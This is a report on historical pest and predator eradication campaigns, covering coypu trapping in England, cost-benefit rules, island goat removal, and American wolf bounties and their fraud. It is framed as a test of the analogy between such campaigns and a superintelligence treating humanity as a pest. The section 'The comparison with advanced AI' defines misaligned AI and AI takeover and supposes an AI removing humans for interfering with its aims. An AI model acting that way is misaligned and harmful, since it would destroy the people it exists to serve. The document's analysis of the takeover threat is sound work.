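# The eradication of predators and pests by humans, and what it suggests about superintelligence

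## What makes an animal a pest, and what eradication means

Between 1981 and 1989, twenty-four trappers removed the coypu, a large South American rodent, from all of eastern England. Fur farmers had brought coypus to Britain in about 1929. Some escaped, and by the early 1960s their descendants were eating crops and burrowing into dyke banks across the region. The trappers removed 34,822 animals, according to *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016).

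People have run similar campaigns against wolves, rats, mice, flies and mosquitoes, mostly because they were losing livestock, crops or lives to these animals. This report covers how people decide on such campaigns and pay for them, why some reach the last animal and others never do, what moved the people who did the killing, and what made them stop. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some people have compared humanity's possible future with the position of these animals, and the history of real campaigns can help us check how far the comparison holds.

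### Pests and vermin

A pest is an animal that people class as harmful to their safety, food, property or some other aim. Plants and microbes can be pests too, but the campaigns that matter here were against animals. Whether an animal is a pest depends on how it affects somebody's interests, so its anatomy alone can't identify it as one. For example, an elephant that bothers nobody in a forest becomes a pest when it enters a field of maize.

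"Vermin" is an older word than "pest" and comes from the Latin *vermis*, a worm. English speakers first used it for the grubs that infest stored food. Later they also used it for rats, mice and cockroaches, and gamekeepers applied it to the predators that took their birds. The word carries more disgust than "pest" but, as with "pest", which animals it covers depends on the region and the speaker's trade.

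Under New Zealand's *Biosecurity Act 1993*, a pest is "an organism specified as a pest in a pest management plan". An animal therefore becomes a pest in law when an authority writes it into a plan for its eradication or management. The Act also has a class of "unwanted organism", which covers, with some exceptions, anything that a chief technical officer believes could do unwanted harm to natural resources or human health. The Act's definition of "organism" excludes human beings, so no plan could list people.

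Whether people consider an animal a pest can depend on where it lives. Australia protects the brushtail possum, a cat-sized marsupial, as a native species. Settlers introduced it to New Zealand in 1837 for the fur trade, and it has become the country's most damaging animal pest, according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Te Ara cites estimates from the early 2000s of 50 to 70 million possums. They strip native trees and infect cattle with bovine tuberculosis. Researchers for New Zealand's Department of Conservation have also used nest cameras to record possums and stoats invading the nests of the kea, a native parrot.

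New Zealanders did not always see the possum as a pest. They released possums into the wild until 1921, according to the national museum, Te Papa. The law at first protected the animals strictly, and until the 1940s trappers needed a licence to take them. Possums presumably ate much the same leaves in 1950 as in 1920, but in those years people learned what the browsing did to the forest and came to care more about the forest than about the fur.

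Even within one country at one time, people can disagree about whether an animal is a pest. New Zealand's national programme, Predator Free 2050, aims to eradicate possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat by 2050. One of the rats is the kiore, which Polynesian settlers brought to the country. The Department of Conservation commissioned Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Analysis of the target pest species for Predator Free 2050*, which includes advice to acknowledge that some Māori groups regard the kiore in their own districts as *taonga*, a treasure.

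*New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050*, on the pet-care site Kinship, reports that the conservation minister announced in November 2025 that feral cats would join the list of targets. These cats live wild and have no relationship with humans or reliance on them. Pet cats belong to the same species and can also kill birds, but they are not targets because people want them.

Calling an animal a pest is a judgement that can be mistaken, so the label is better evidence of what people believe about the animal than of what it does. People in some places kill owls, chameleons and moles because folklore links them with bad luck, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Persecution*. The chapter also warns that culling bats to stop them spreading disease may make the disease more common.

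### Control, eradication, extirpation and extinction

Calling an animal a pest does not settle what to do about it. Robertson and colleagues reviewed fifteen large programmes against introduced mammals in Britain, Ireland and Belgium, and compared them with ordinary pest control. They found three different aims:

- Eradication, which clears an area completely and leaves no immediate prospect that animals will return from next door. The coypu campaign belongs here, as do several campaigns against muskrats in the 1930s.
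- Complete removal with ongoing effort, which also clears the area, but where somebody has to keep trapping at the edge, maintain a fence or watch for newcomers.
- Control, which holds numbers down so as to limit damage or spread. Complete removal might be welcome, but nobody has made it the goal. Most gamekeeping and most traditional pest control is of this kind.

Robertson and colleagues adopt an older, strict definition of eradication as the complete and permanent removal of all wild populations of an alien species from a defined area in a time-limited campaign. The word applies equally well to native animals such as wolves, since nothing else in the definition depends on the species being alien.

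Eradication, unlike control, has a time limit, so the people doing the work lose their jobs when it ends. In WISEArchive's oral history *A life with introduced animals*, Simon Baker, deputy head of the government laboratory that planned the trapping, describes how the organisers of the coypu campaign dealt with this problem. They set the campaign up for ten years and promised the trappers a bonus of three years' pay if they finished within six. After the sixth year the bonus would shrink daily until the tenth. The trappers missed the six-year mark by a few weeks and collected nearly all of it.

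An earlier campaign against the same animal aimed at eradication but achieved only control. East Anglia may have had as many as 200,000 coypus by the early 1960s. In 1962 trappers began at the outer edge of the coypus' range and worked inwards in rings towards the Broads, the wetlands where the animals were most numerous. Coypus in the Broads kept breeding and spread back into areas the trappers had cleared. The very hard winter of 1962–63 then killed perhaps 90 per cent of the population, which made the trapping look more effective than it was. The campaign ended a few years later with numbers low, but the population recovered after a run of mild winters.

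In the second campaign the organisers divided the region into nine parts and sent most trappers to those where the catch per trapper had been highest in the previous quarter. Numbers fell at a similar rate everywhere, so no dense population remained to restock the other parts. Baker's slides on the campaign, hosted by the European project ENDURE, give a population of about 6,000 adults in 1981. The final count of animals removed was nearly six times that, because it included young animals and because coypus breed all year round, with five or six to a litter. Eradicating a population requires killing both the animals alive at the start and their offspring, faster than the survivors can reproduce.

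Nobody can observe the moment of success, either. A run of empty traps may mean that the animals have gone or that the last few avoid traps. To check the trappers' claim, laboratory staff put out small rafts loaded with carrots and looked for tooth marks and droppings. When the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, ended the campaign on 11 January 1989, he told Parliament that "no one can claim with certainty" that the wild coypu was extinct in Britain (Hansard, 1989). The laboratory's staff caught one more coypu, an old male, that December.

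Complete removal with ongoing effort is easy to confuse with eradication because both leave an area clear of the pest, but after a removal the pest reinvades if the effort at the edge stops. Trappers cleared the Welsh island of Anglesey of grey squirrels between 1998 and 2013, taking 6,397. Squirrels can still cross the road and rail bridges from the mainland, so trapping has had to continue along a strip of the opposite coast. Robertson and colleagues count twelve of their fifteen programmes as successes, and three of the twelve, including Anglesey, are removals of this kind.

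A current example comes from the South Island of New Zealand, where a local project has removed possums from the Otago Peninsula. In *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026), the New Zealand Government announced NZ$3.9 million over three years for the next stage. The money will pay for removing stoats, feral cats and possums from neighbouring areas, and for monitoring and rapid responses to keep the peninsula free of possums, which can walk back in from adjoining land. If the national programme ever cleared the whole country, there would be no adjoining land for possums to return from, and the result could be eradication in the strict sense.

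Control takes less effort from everyone involved than eradication does, but it has to continue indefinitely. Between 1950 and 1970 the British government paid for local action against coypus, mink, rabbits and grey squirrels, either by funding control groups or through bounties. A bounty is a payment for each animal killed, made on proof such as a scalp or tail. The schemes may have reduced numbers locally, but they did not eradicate any of these animals.

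"Extirpation" and "extinction" describe outcomes, whereas "control" and "eradication" describe what people are trying to do. Extirpation is the disappearance of a species from an area, whatever the cause, while it survives elsewhere. The wolf, for example, vanished from England by about 1500 but still lives across much of Europe, Asia and North America. Extinction is the disappearance of a species from the whole world. MacGregor was using the word in its everyday sense when he spoke of the coypu as possibly "extinct in Britain". In the stricter sense, the coypu was extirpated there, and the species as a whole was in no danger. A successful eradication always extirpates the animal from the area, but it causes extinction only if every surviving member of the species lives there, which is much rarer.

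### Threat, use and side effect

People have destroyed far more animal populations than they ever set out to eradicate. Conservationists have a standard list of the ways in which this happens, which Salafsky, Salzer and colleagues (2008) set out in *A Standard Lexicon for Biodiversity Conservation*. They put hunting, fur trapping, fishing, accidental catches, predator control and pest control together under one heading, the use of wild biological resources, and they put the spread of farming under another. For a conservation project this makes sense, because its staff need to know which activity to stop. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to know why the stronger species is killing the weaker one. A sorting by motive cuts across that list and gives three routes to destruction:

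- Threat. People kill the animal because of what it does to them, as when United States government hunters killed wolves to protect cattle and sheep.
- Use. People kill the animal for what its body yields, as whalers killed whales for oil and meat.
- Side effect. People are doing something else, and the animal dies of it. Settlers who ploughed and grazed the river valleys of the American West probably destroyed the breeding grounds of the Rocky Mountain locust without intending to.

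The motives can overlap, since a hunter who shoots a wolf to save his sheep may well sell the pelt. One motive can also follow another, as in England, where people brought in coypus for their fur and later killed them as a threat.

The division is worth keeping because each motive implies a different attitude to the last survivors. A whaler has some reason to leave enough whales for next year, though competition with other whalers often leads him to ignore it. A farmer ploughing a field is indifferent to the insects in the soil and loses nothing if some survive. Somebody who kills a population because it is a threat may have a reason to kill every animal, since a few survivors can breed and bring the problem back. That reason is often too weak to justify the expense, which is why so much pest work stops at control. But only the threat motive makes the death of the last animal a goal in itself,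 and that kind of killing is the subject here.

### The comparison with advanced AI

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, and in an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems would seize effectively all power. The claim to be tested is that a superintelligence could remove humanity for interfering with its aims, as humans remove pests. This is narrower than the claim that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. An AI that ruined the human food supply while pursuing an unrelated project would resemble the settler with his plough, and we could learn little about it from the history of pest campaigns. The comparison with pests holds only if a superintelligence would judge humans to be a threat and would prefer removing them to controlling them or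 leaving them alone.

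## When killing every last animal is worth the cost

People with a pest on their land can tolerate it, pay every year to control it and bear the remaining damage, or pay a large sum once to try to eradicate it. Tolerance makes sense where control would cost more than the damage it prevents. Where control is worth the cost, people still have to choose between paying for it indefinitely and attempting eradication.

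### The cost rule

Let c be the yearly cost of control and d the damage the animals still do each year despite it. Let r be the discount rate, the percentage by which people value money less for each year they have to wait for it. Let E be the one-off cost of an eradication campaign and p its chance of success.

Control for ever costs c + d every year. In today's money that endless series of payments is worth (c + d)/r, because a fund of that size, earning interest at the rate r, would pay out c + d each year without shrinking. A successful campaign saves the whole amount and a failed one saves nothing, so the expected saving is p times the total. Eradication therefore pays when

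E < p(c + d)/r

Suppose control costs $500,000 a year and the remaining damage is $1.5 million, so that c + d is $2 million. For p we can use 0.88, the success rate that *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found for completed campaigns on islands. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the endless payments are worth $40 million and a campaign should cost at most $35.2 million. At 10 per cent, the limit falls to $17.6 million. A $25 million campaign against the same animals, doing the same damage, is therefore worth the cost to a government that discounts at 5 per cent but not to one that discounts at 10 per cent.

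Eradication therefore makes more sense the more patient people are. As r approaches zero, the limit rises without bound, so somebody who cared about the distant future as much as the present would pay almost any price to be rid of a pest permanently. Impatient people do better with control, which spreads the cost over time.

The rule also assumes that success comes at once, and delay makes the discount rate matter even more. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a mid-1990s study posted online in 2020, the Australian government scientists Bomford and O'Brien (2020) imagined a campaign that costs $16 a hectare each year for ten years and then yields benefits of $8 a hectare each year for ever. With no discounting, the campaign has paid for itself by year 30. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it never pays for itself, because the present value of the costs is about $98 a hectare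 and that of the benefits is only about $31.

*Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication* (Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues, 2007) compares Italy's policy of permanent control with the English eradication campaign of the 1980s, which cost about €5 million over 11 years. Between 1995 and 2000, Italian authorities spent €2.6 million on killing 220,688 coypus, yet the animals still caused €11.6 million of damage, and both figures were rising. Panzacchi and colleagues conclude that even a very expensive eradication can be a good investment. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of eradication, since Italy was trapping and shooting coypus over about eight times the area that they give for the English campaign.

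In Italy, coypu control and damage together cost about €3.8 million in 2000. Saving that much every year, discounted at 5 per cent, is worth about €75 million. If clearing the whole Italian range cost as much per square kilometre as clearing East Anglia, the bill would be roughly €64 million, and by our rule the campaign would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 85 per cent. This estimate is rough, because Robertson and colleagues count a larger area as cleared in the English campaign, and their lower cost per square kilometre would bring the bill down to about €18 million. But Panzacchi and colleagues think the coypu is now too widespread in Italy for anyone to eradicate. If they are right, the chance of success is close to zero, and the campaign would not be worthwhile at either cost.

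Italy could have acted more cheaply when it had few coypus, but they did little damage then, so few people would have seen a reason to pay. Panzacchi and colleagues describe Spain as being in this position, with only a few hundred coypus in a few colonies and authorities who had not considered a plan to remove them.

### Why the last animals cost most

John Parkes, a New Zealand ecologist whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, warned managers that a campaign to eradicate a pest has failed if it kills only 99 per cent of the animals. Killing the last 1 per cent can also take a large share of the budget.

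The last animals cost the most to kill mainly because they take the longest to find. Hunters walking through an area with 1,000 goats soon meet one. If only ten are left, each takes about a hundred times as long to find. In a simple model, each kill costs $1,000 divided by the number of animals left, so the first costs $1 and the last costs $1,000. The first 900 kills cost about $2,300 altogether, and the last 100 cost about $5,200. The last ten alone cost about $2,900, more than the first 900.

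In real campaigns, the last animals also cost far more to remove than the rest. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago Island for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 took a year and a half and cost $2 million, or about $2,000 each, compared with about $52 each for the others. The very last goats cost over $10,000 each. *Factors and costs associated with removal of a newly established population* (Fischer, Snow and colleagues, 2020) describes the removal of 376 wild pigs from a county in Illinois. Staff spent 6.8 hours per pig on the first 99 per cent and 122.8 hours per pig on the last 1 per cent, and the cost per pig rose 84-fold.

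Human diseases can follow the pattern too. The World Health Organization (WHO) aims to eradicate the Guinea worm, a parasite that caused only 25 reported cases in 2016. By then the cost per case was higher than ever, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017).

The model also helps explain an odd finding about the large European campaigns. Robertson and colleagues found that a campaign's area predicted the effort it needed very well, and that adding the number of animals removed did not significantly improve the prediction. In the model, starting with 2,000 animals instead of 1,000 in the same area raises the total cost by only 9 per cent, because the extra animals are the easy ones to catch. Doubling the area, by contrast, doubles the searching needed to find each animal.

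Some methods don't require people to search for the animals. Spreading poison bait across a whole island costs the same whether it kills ten rats or ten thousand. When people release sterilised insects so that wild ones mate with them and produce no offspring, the last wild insects are the easiest to remove.

The last animals are expensive to kill, but stopping early can cost more, because the survivors breed and have to be culled every year. Suppose the goats in the model increase by 75 per cent a year, a rate that Bomford and O'Brien cite for feral goats after culling. Holding the population at 100 means killing 75 goats a year at about $10 each, or $750. Holding it at 10 means killing seven or eight a year at about $100 each, again about $750. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, spending $750 a year for ever is equivalent to spending $15,000 now, nearly three times the $5,200 it would take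 to kill the last hundred. The $5,200 leaves out the cost of killing kids born during the final hunt, but the margin is wide.

*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows a related result for vaccination. Where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to vaccinate at a low rate or to eradicate the disease, and never to vaccinate at a high rate forever. A country that vaccinates nearly enough people to end a disease pays almost the full price of eradication every year and can never stop.

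So the expense of killing the last animals does not by itself rule out eradication. The greater problem is usually that a campaign cannot reach the last animals, or that other animals replace those killed.

### Bomford and O'Brien's six conditions

Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* describes two ways to judge whether an eradication is feasible. Managers can look for a precedent against the same pest in similar circumstances, or check whether the case meets the necessary conditions. Bomford and O'Brien drew up six conditions. A campaign must meet all of the first three to succeed, while the other three mostly determine whether eradication is a better choice than control.

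**Removal must be faster than breeding at every density.** Culling leaves more food for the survivors, which then breed faster and live longer. Culled populations of feral pigs can grow by 86 per cent a year, so hunters who killed 46 per cent of the pigs every year would only hold the number steady. If the kill rate drops as animals become scarce, the population stops falling once births match kills. The ecologist Graeme Caughley wrote that most attempts at eradication had ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", meaning that hunters kept killing animals that breeding then replaced. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, a campaign against goats lasted 12 years. The survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, the vegetation grew back and hid them, and their birth rate doubled because they had more to eat. Hunters did eventually kill all the goats, but finding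 the last one took 1,000 hunter-days.

**Nothing must come in from outside.** If animals can return, eradication is temporary. California has eradicated the oriental fruit fly 15 times. How far animals travel can matter more than how fast they breed. Britain got rid of muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but spread slowly. A British campaign against mink, which breed more slowly but spread much further, failed. People can also bring animals back. Carrion and colleagues count nine reintroductions of goats to cleared Galápagos islands since 2000. Some fishermen left goats as a source of food, and a few people used them to put pressure on the national park over fishing permits. A sign at a protest in 2004 carried a threat to put goats on Fernandina, a large island that had never had any.

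A barrier can keep newcomers out, but it is a continuing cost, as on Anglesey. In the Yathong reserve in New South Wales, staff poisoned foxes to protect the mallee fowl, a rare ground-nesting bird. The first round of baiting cost A$18,000, and baiting around the edge to stop foxes returning cost about A$16,000 a year. A manager applying the rule would have to subtract that yearly cost from the saving.

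**Every animal that can breed must be at risk.** If some animals never enter traps, or can survive the poison, they are the ones left to breed, and if the trait is heritable, their offspring will be harder to kill by the same method. More trapping won't kill the animals that avoid traps, but a second method may. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, hunters used traps, poison and trained dogs against possums, so that an animal that avoided one was still exposed to another.

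**People must be able to detect the survivors.** Unless they can measure the population even when few animals are left, they can't tell whether the campaign is making progress or when to stop. They may stop too early and let the population recover, or keep paying hunters to search empty land. The review *Feral goat eradications on islands* gives failure to detect and remove the last goats as a common reason for unsuccessful campaigns. One solution is the "Judas goat", which hunters fit with a radio collar and release. Goats seek company, so it leads the hunters to the others. The method does not work on less sociable animals such as feral pigs.

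**The discounted benefits must exceed those of control.** This is the cost rule, extended to include losses to people who profit from the pest and the deaths of other animals. Australia exports feral pig meat, for example, and the exporters might expect compensation if the pigs disappeared. The trappers who cleared Britain of muskrats caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. A campaign that fails this condition may still remove the pest, but the money would have done more good elsewhere.

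**The campaign needs political support.** Hunters need access to every property, because one owner who refuses can shelter a breeding population. Opponents can also go to court. When the United States Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy then had to use only non-lethal methods, which did not work. The island has since been cleared of goats, according to Carrion and colleagues.

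Bomford and O'Brien applied the conditions to three Australian cases. Their question marks stand for judgements they were unsure of.

| Condition | Goats, mainland | Rabbits, mainland | Foxes, Yathong reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal faster than breeding | no? | no? | yes |
| No immigration | no | yes | ? |
| All breeders at risk | yes? | no? | yes |
| Survivors detectable | no? | no? | ? |
| Benefits above those of control | no? | no | yes? |
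| Political support | ? | yes? | yes |

Goats fail the immigration criterion because some escape from farms. Eradicating rabbits would probably have public support, but the cost would be extreme and no combination of methods seemed likely to find the last of them. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, and they advised most managers to choose control instead.

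### The country that does the least

A pest that lives in many countries is also harder to eradicate, because each government decides for itself. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem for infectious diseases in *Global Disease Eradication*.

Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person would infect in a population without immunity. If a country vaccinates some of its people, one case leads on average to R₀ multiplied by the unvaccinated fraction of the population, and the disease dies out when that number falls below one. The country must therefore vaccinate at least 1 − 1/R₀ of its population. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83 per cent. Worldwide eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so success "hinges on the country that does the least", a phrase Barrett borrows from the economists Sandler and Arce. If all countries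 but one vaccinate everybody and the last vaccinates half its people, the disease survives there and can spread again.

That country may have good reasons for doing little. It would pay for its own campaign, while most of the benefit would go to the rest of the world, which could stop vaccinating. Its neighbours' success also means it imports fewer infections, so it has less to gain at home from finishing. The cost rule can therefore hold for the world but fail for the one country that could complete the eradication. The country may also have more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on eliminating infectious diseases, points out that during the smallpox campaign Ethiopia had a famine to deal with, and the smallpox circulating there was a mild form.

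Other countries can pay instead. Barrett estimates in *Eradication versus control* that ending smallpox cost about $100 million in international funding and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those savings have a present value of $45 billion, 450 times the cost. His other paper gives a ratio of about 90 to 1. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, mostly by no longer vaccinating, so it would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill itself.

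Even so, the campaign nearly ran out of money. In its first seven years, donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett suggests that each rich country hoped others would pay, and that within each country the benefits were spread across so many people that nobody lobbied hard for eradication. Since a return this large could barely attract funding, we should not expect governments to carry out every eradication that passes the cost rule.

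People also disagree about who should decide. Gebre (2021) argued that the countries that have a disease should take the lead, because eradication campaigns draw money and staff from other health programmes. Hopkins, Ijaz and colleagues (2021) answered in *Reply to: Rethinking disease eradication* that such campaigns also strengthen health systems. Most of them worked for the Carter Center, which helps to run the Guinea worm campaign. Both sides are arguing about what belongs in E, and the answer may be different for the country that hosts a campaign and the donors that want it finished.

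### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no term for the animals' interests. E covers wages, traps and helicopters, and d covers losses to people or to things they value. An animal's pain or death counts only if someone minds enough to pay for gentler methods or to sue, as happened on San Clemente.

Taking the animals' interests into account would sometimes favour eradication over control. Italy killed 64,338 coypus in 2000 alone, nearly twice as many as the English trappers removed in their whole campaign, and had no prospect of stopping. Someone who wanted fewer violent deaths might therefore prefer eradication, but someone who thought that the coypus' descendants had a claim to exist, or that the population had value in itself, would not. The cost rule cannot settle this disagreement because it gives no weight to either concern.

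The figures for damage are also weak. Bomford and O'Brien describe most of the information on damage by vertebrate pests as "qualitative, correlative, or anecdotal", and much of it comes from people who want the animals gone. Even the unusually careful Italian study relied on questionnaires sent to the offices that pay compensation or manage coypus and waterways. Repairs to riverbanks made up three-quarters of the total cost, and the water authorities had to estimate how much of their routine maintenance was due to coypus. An office that wants money for trapping has some reason to estimate high. But Panzacchi and colleagues think their total is too low, because some offices did not compensate farmers fully.

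Errors of this kind can reverse a decision. In the worked example, the damage was $1.5 million a year and the limit at 5 per cent was $35.2 million. If farmers had reported twice the true damage, the correct limit would be $22 million, and the $25 million campaign would lose money.

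## From bounties to government hunters: removing the wolf

English colonists in Massachusetts Bay enacted a bounty on wolves in 1630, ten years after the *Mayflower* landed. Wolves then lived across nearly all of North America. By 1969 they remained in only five American states, and perhaps in small numbers in Wyoming, as Curnow reported in *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana* (1969). For most of that time, people paid a bounty for each dead wolf. In the early twentieth century, officials and some ranchers came to doubt that bounties could eliminate the remaining wolves, and the federal government began paying hunters a salary.

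### How a bounty works

In 1843, American settlers in Oregon's Willamette Valley formed the Oregon Wolf Association and charged each settler $5 to fund bounties on predators. The association offered 50 cents for a coyote scalp, $1.50 for a lynx, $2 for a bear, $3 for a wolf and $5 for a mountain lion (Binus, 2005). Only white people and their descendants could collect the full amount, while Indians received half.

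By the early 1900s a hunter could often collect from several payers for the same wolf. Vernon Bailey of the Biological Survey, the wildlife office of the United States Department of Agriculture, studied wolves in Wyoming and New Mexico in the spring of 1906. He reported in *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves* (1907) that the local stockmen's association in Wyoming's upper Green River Valley paid $10 for a pup, $20 for a grown male and $40 for a pregnant female. The county and the state each added $3. Many large ranchers also paid bounties, and a prime skin sold for $4 to $6.

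Ranchers thought these prices were cheap. Bailey estimated that a wolf in New Mexico's Gila Forest Reserve killed about a hundred cattle a year, worth at least $1,000. He based this estimate on the movements of four wolves and on conversations with ranchers, and he admitted that nobody could determine the actual number killed.

State bounties used public money, so ranchers had to win over people who owned no cattle. In Montana, mining interests dominated the 1889 legislature and refused to pay for another bounty. The stockmen publicised their losses, and in 1894 they reported losing an average of 22.5 per cent of their calves. Curnow doubts the figure, because the industry could not have survived such losses for more than a year or two. The legislature passed a $3 bounty in 1895, and the reports of high losses stopped almost immediately. A later law taxed all livestock in the state to pay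 for bounties, and ranchers in valleys with few wolves complained that they were paying to protect other people's herds.

Many bounty laws also required hunters to cut off the animal's head, feet or ears so that nobody could claim twice for it. This often ruined the skin, which might be worth more than the state bounty. Bailey suggested cutting a four-inch slit in the middle of the hide instead. A furrier could sew it up so that it didn't show in the fur, but an official could still see it on the inside.

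A hunter paid by the head stops when the next animal would cost more to catch than it would earn. In the goat model used earlier, each kill costs $1,000 divided by the number of animals left, so a hunter who earns b dollars per goat stops when 1,000/b goats remain. He leaves 100 goats alive at $10 a head and ten at $100 a head. The payer has to double the bounty to halve the number of survivors.

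Montana's legislature kept raising its price. Curnow counted the wolves that hunters presented for payment in the state's bounty books:

| Period | Bounty for an adult | Bounty for a pup | Wolves presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | $3 | $3 | 5,866 |
| 1898 | $3 | $3 | 4,780 |
| First full year after the 1899 law | $5 | $2 | 3,832 |
| First nine months after the 1901 law | $5 | $5 | 5,341 |
| 1903 | $5 | $3 | 2,785 |
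| 1904 | $5 | $3 | 3,701 |
| 1906 | $10 | $3 | 1,743 |
| 1912 | $15 | $3 | 1,233 |

Hunters responded strongly to the relative bounties for pups and adults. When the two became equal in 1901, hunters searched for dens, and pups made up nearly three-quarters of the animals they brought in. When the legislature cut the bounty for a pup to $3, the number of pups brought in fell from 3,938 to 1,446. The bounty for an adult had less effect. The number of wolves brought in fell by two-thirds between 1904 and 1912, even though the adult bounty tripled.

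Riley, Nesslage and Maurer (2004), in *Dynamics of early wolf and cougar eradication efforts in Montana*, studied the state's bounty records from 1902 to 1930. The number of bounties paid for wolves fell from 4,116 in 1903 to none by 1928. Their count for 1903 is well above Curnow's, perhaps because they divided the years differently, but both series show a steep decline. The number fell while the bounty per wolf was rising, which is hard to explain unless wolves were becoming scarce. Had the bounty not been rising, the decline might have meant only that hunters had found better work.

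Riley and colleagues also found that bounty payments were most concentrated on the prairie, and that hunters there turned in the most pups per adult. If payments reflect where wolves lived, wolves were most numerous and bred best on the prairie, where they no longer lived in 2004.

The bounty accounts for only part of the decline. Montana paid $342,764 for 80,730 wolves between 1883 and 1918, but more than 80 per cent of the entries in its books were for fewer than five pelts. Curnow concludes that people would have killed many of these wolves without the bounty. After 1909, farmers also settled much of eastern Montana, including areas where wolves had denned.

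### Where bounties break down

Bounty offices sometimes paid for wolves killed elsewhere, or for other animals. In Montana, people claimed bounties for wolves killed in other states, and careless inspectors paid for the pelts of domestic dogs. If an inspector failed to punch a hide properly, someone could claim on it twice. Bailey found that some county officials paid the wolf bounty for coyotes because they couldn't tell a large coyote from a small wolf. He thought fraud had almost ruined the wolf records of some states, which is a reason to treat all bounty totals with caution, including Montana's.

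Hunters could also make money by leaving wolves alive, while ranchers went on losing calves. Bailey often heard men boast that they knew where dens were and were letting the pups grow up for the higher bounty. In the Green River Valley, the association, the county and the state together paid $16 for a pup, $26 for a grown male and $46 for a pregnant female. Ignoring the wait, a hunter would gain on average by sparing a male pup if his chance of killing it later was above 62 per cent, or a female pup if his chance of killing her when she was pregnant was above 35 per cent.

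A rancher who paid well could clear his own land of wolves, but only temporarily. Bryant Brooks, later the governor of Wyoming, paid $10 each for 50 wolves in one year and nearly cleared his range. According to Bailey, wolves from neighbouring areas always restocked such land before long. Each rancher's success depended on what the others did, just as a country trying to eradicate a disease depends on other countries. Professional hunters also moved to wherever the bounty was highest.

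Wyoming paid $67,866 in bounties for 20,819 wolves over the eleven years in which it recorded wolves separately. Bailey could not conclude from these records that the number of wolves had fallen markedly. His own observations suggest that wolves may have been breeding faster than hunters killed them. In the Green River Valley he found four dens with 32 pups in them, and he thought there were two or three more dens. Six or seven litters of that size would add about 50 wolves a year, but as far as he could learn, hunters had killed only 16 between the previous autumn and that spring.

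Other states had similar experiences. Bailey quotes T. S. Palmer, who reviewed the bounty laws for the Department of Agriculture in 1896 and found no species that bounties had exterminated in any state. Virginia offered wolf bounties for more than two hundred years before its wolves disappeared in the mid-nineteenth century. In New Hampshire, a few towns accounted for a large number of bears, and the state treasurer wrote drily of their success in "breeding wild animals for the State market". New York withdrew its bear bounty in 1895 because hunters claimed it for more bears every year.

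The bounty has to go up as the animals become scarce, and a higher bounty makes cheating more profitable. Few people would bother to smuggle a wolf across a state line or raise one in a pen for $3, but both might pay well at the price needed to make someone hunt for the last wolf in a county. Palmer warned that the danger of fraud grew with the rate, and added that hardly any state had managed to pay a high rate for more than a few months.

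The best-documented case of people farming a pest for its bounty comes from Hanoi under French rule. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini that he found the first records by chance in a colonial archive in Provence. The French had built modern sewers under their part of the city, and brown rats arriving on ships and trains had moved into them. Scientists had recently learned that rat fleas spread plague, which was moving out of southern China. Vietnamese sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt rats underground, so in 1902 officials offered the public about a cent for each tail.

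The forms that Vann found run from April to July 1902. They begin with a few hundred dead rats a day and soon reach 7,000 to 14,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the highest count at 20,112, on 21 June. After about three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats by cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam. The counts then dropped to a few dozen a day and finally to zero. Nobody knows how many of the rats in the earlier totals had died, because the tails could have come from living rats.

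Economists more often tell a story about cobras. The British in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. When officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) finds little historical evidence for this, and Friends of Snakes' *cobra effect* concludes that it almost certainly never happened. Without a record from the time, the story is unproven. The Hanoi case illustrates the same problem and is documented.

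### Dens, poison and mange

Bailey's remedy was to teach people to kill wolves more efficiently. He wrote his report for ranchers, trappers and forest rangers, and most of it consists of instructions.

He thought that killing pups in their dens was the surest and cheapest way to keep wolf numbers down. In Wyoming, wolves gave birth mostly in March and early April, in caves, among rocks or in enlarged badger holes, usually on steep south-facing slopes. Snow was often still on the ground then, and almost every track led to or from a den. Since wolves hunt mainly at night, a rider would follow an evening track backwards to the den and a morning track forwards. The mother usually slipped away before the rider arrived. He could then crawl in and take the pups, or pull them out with a hook on a stick.

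Den hunting also avoided the difficulty of catching wary adult wolves. Most wolves that trappers caught were less than a year old. Bailey thought a wolf that survived to its third year had an excellent chance of dying of old age, and he failed completely to trap or poison the old wolves around the dens he studied. But if hunters find the dens every spring, they don't need to catch the parents, because the old wolves eventually die and leave no young to replace them.

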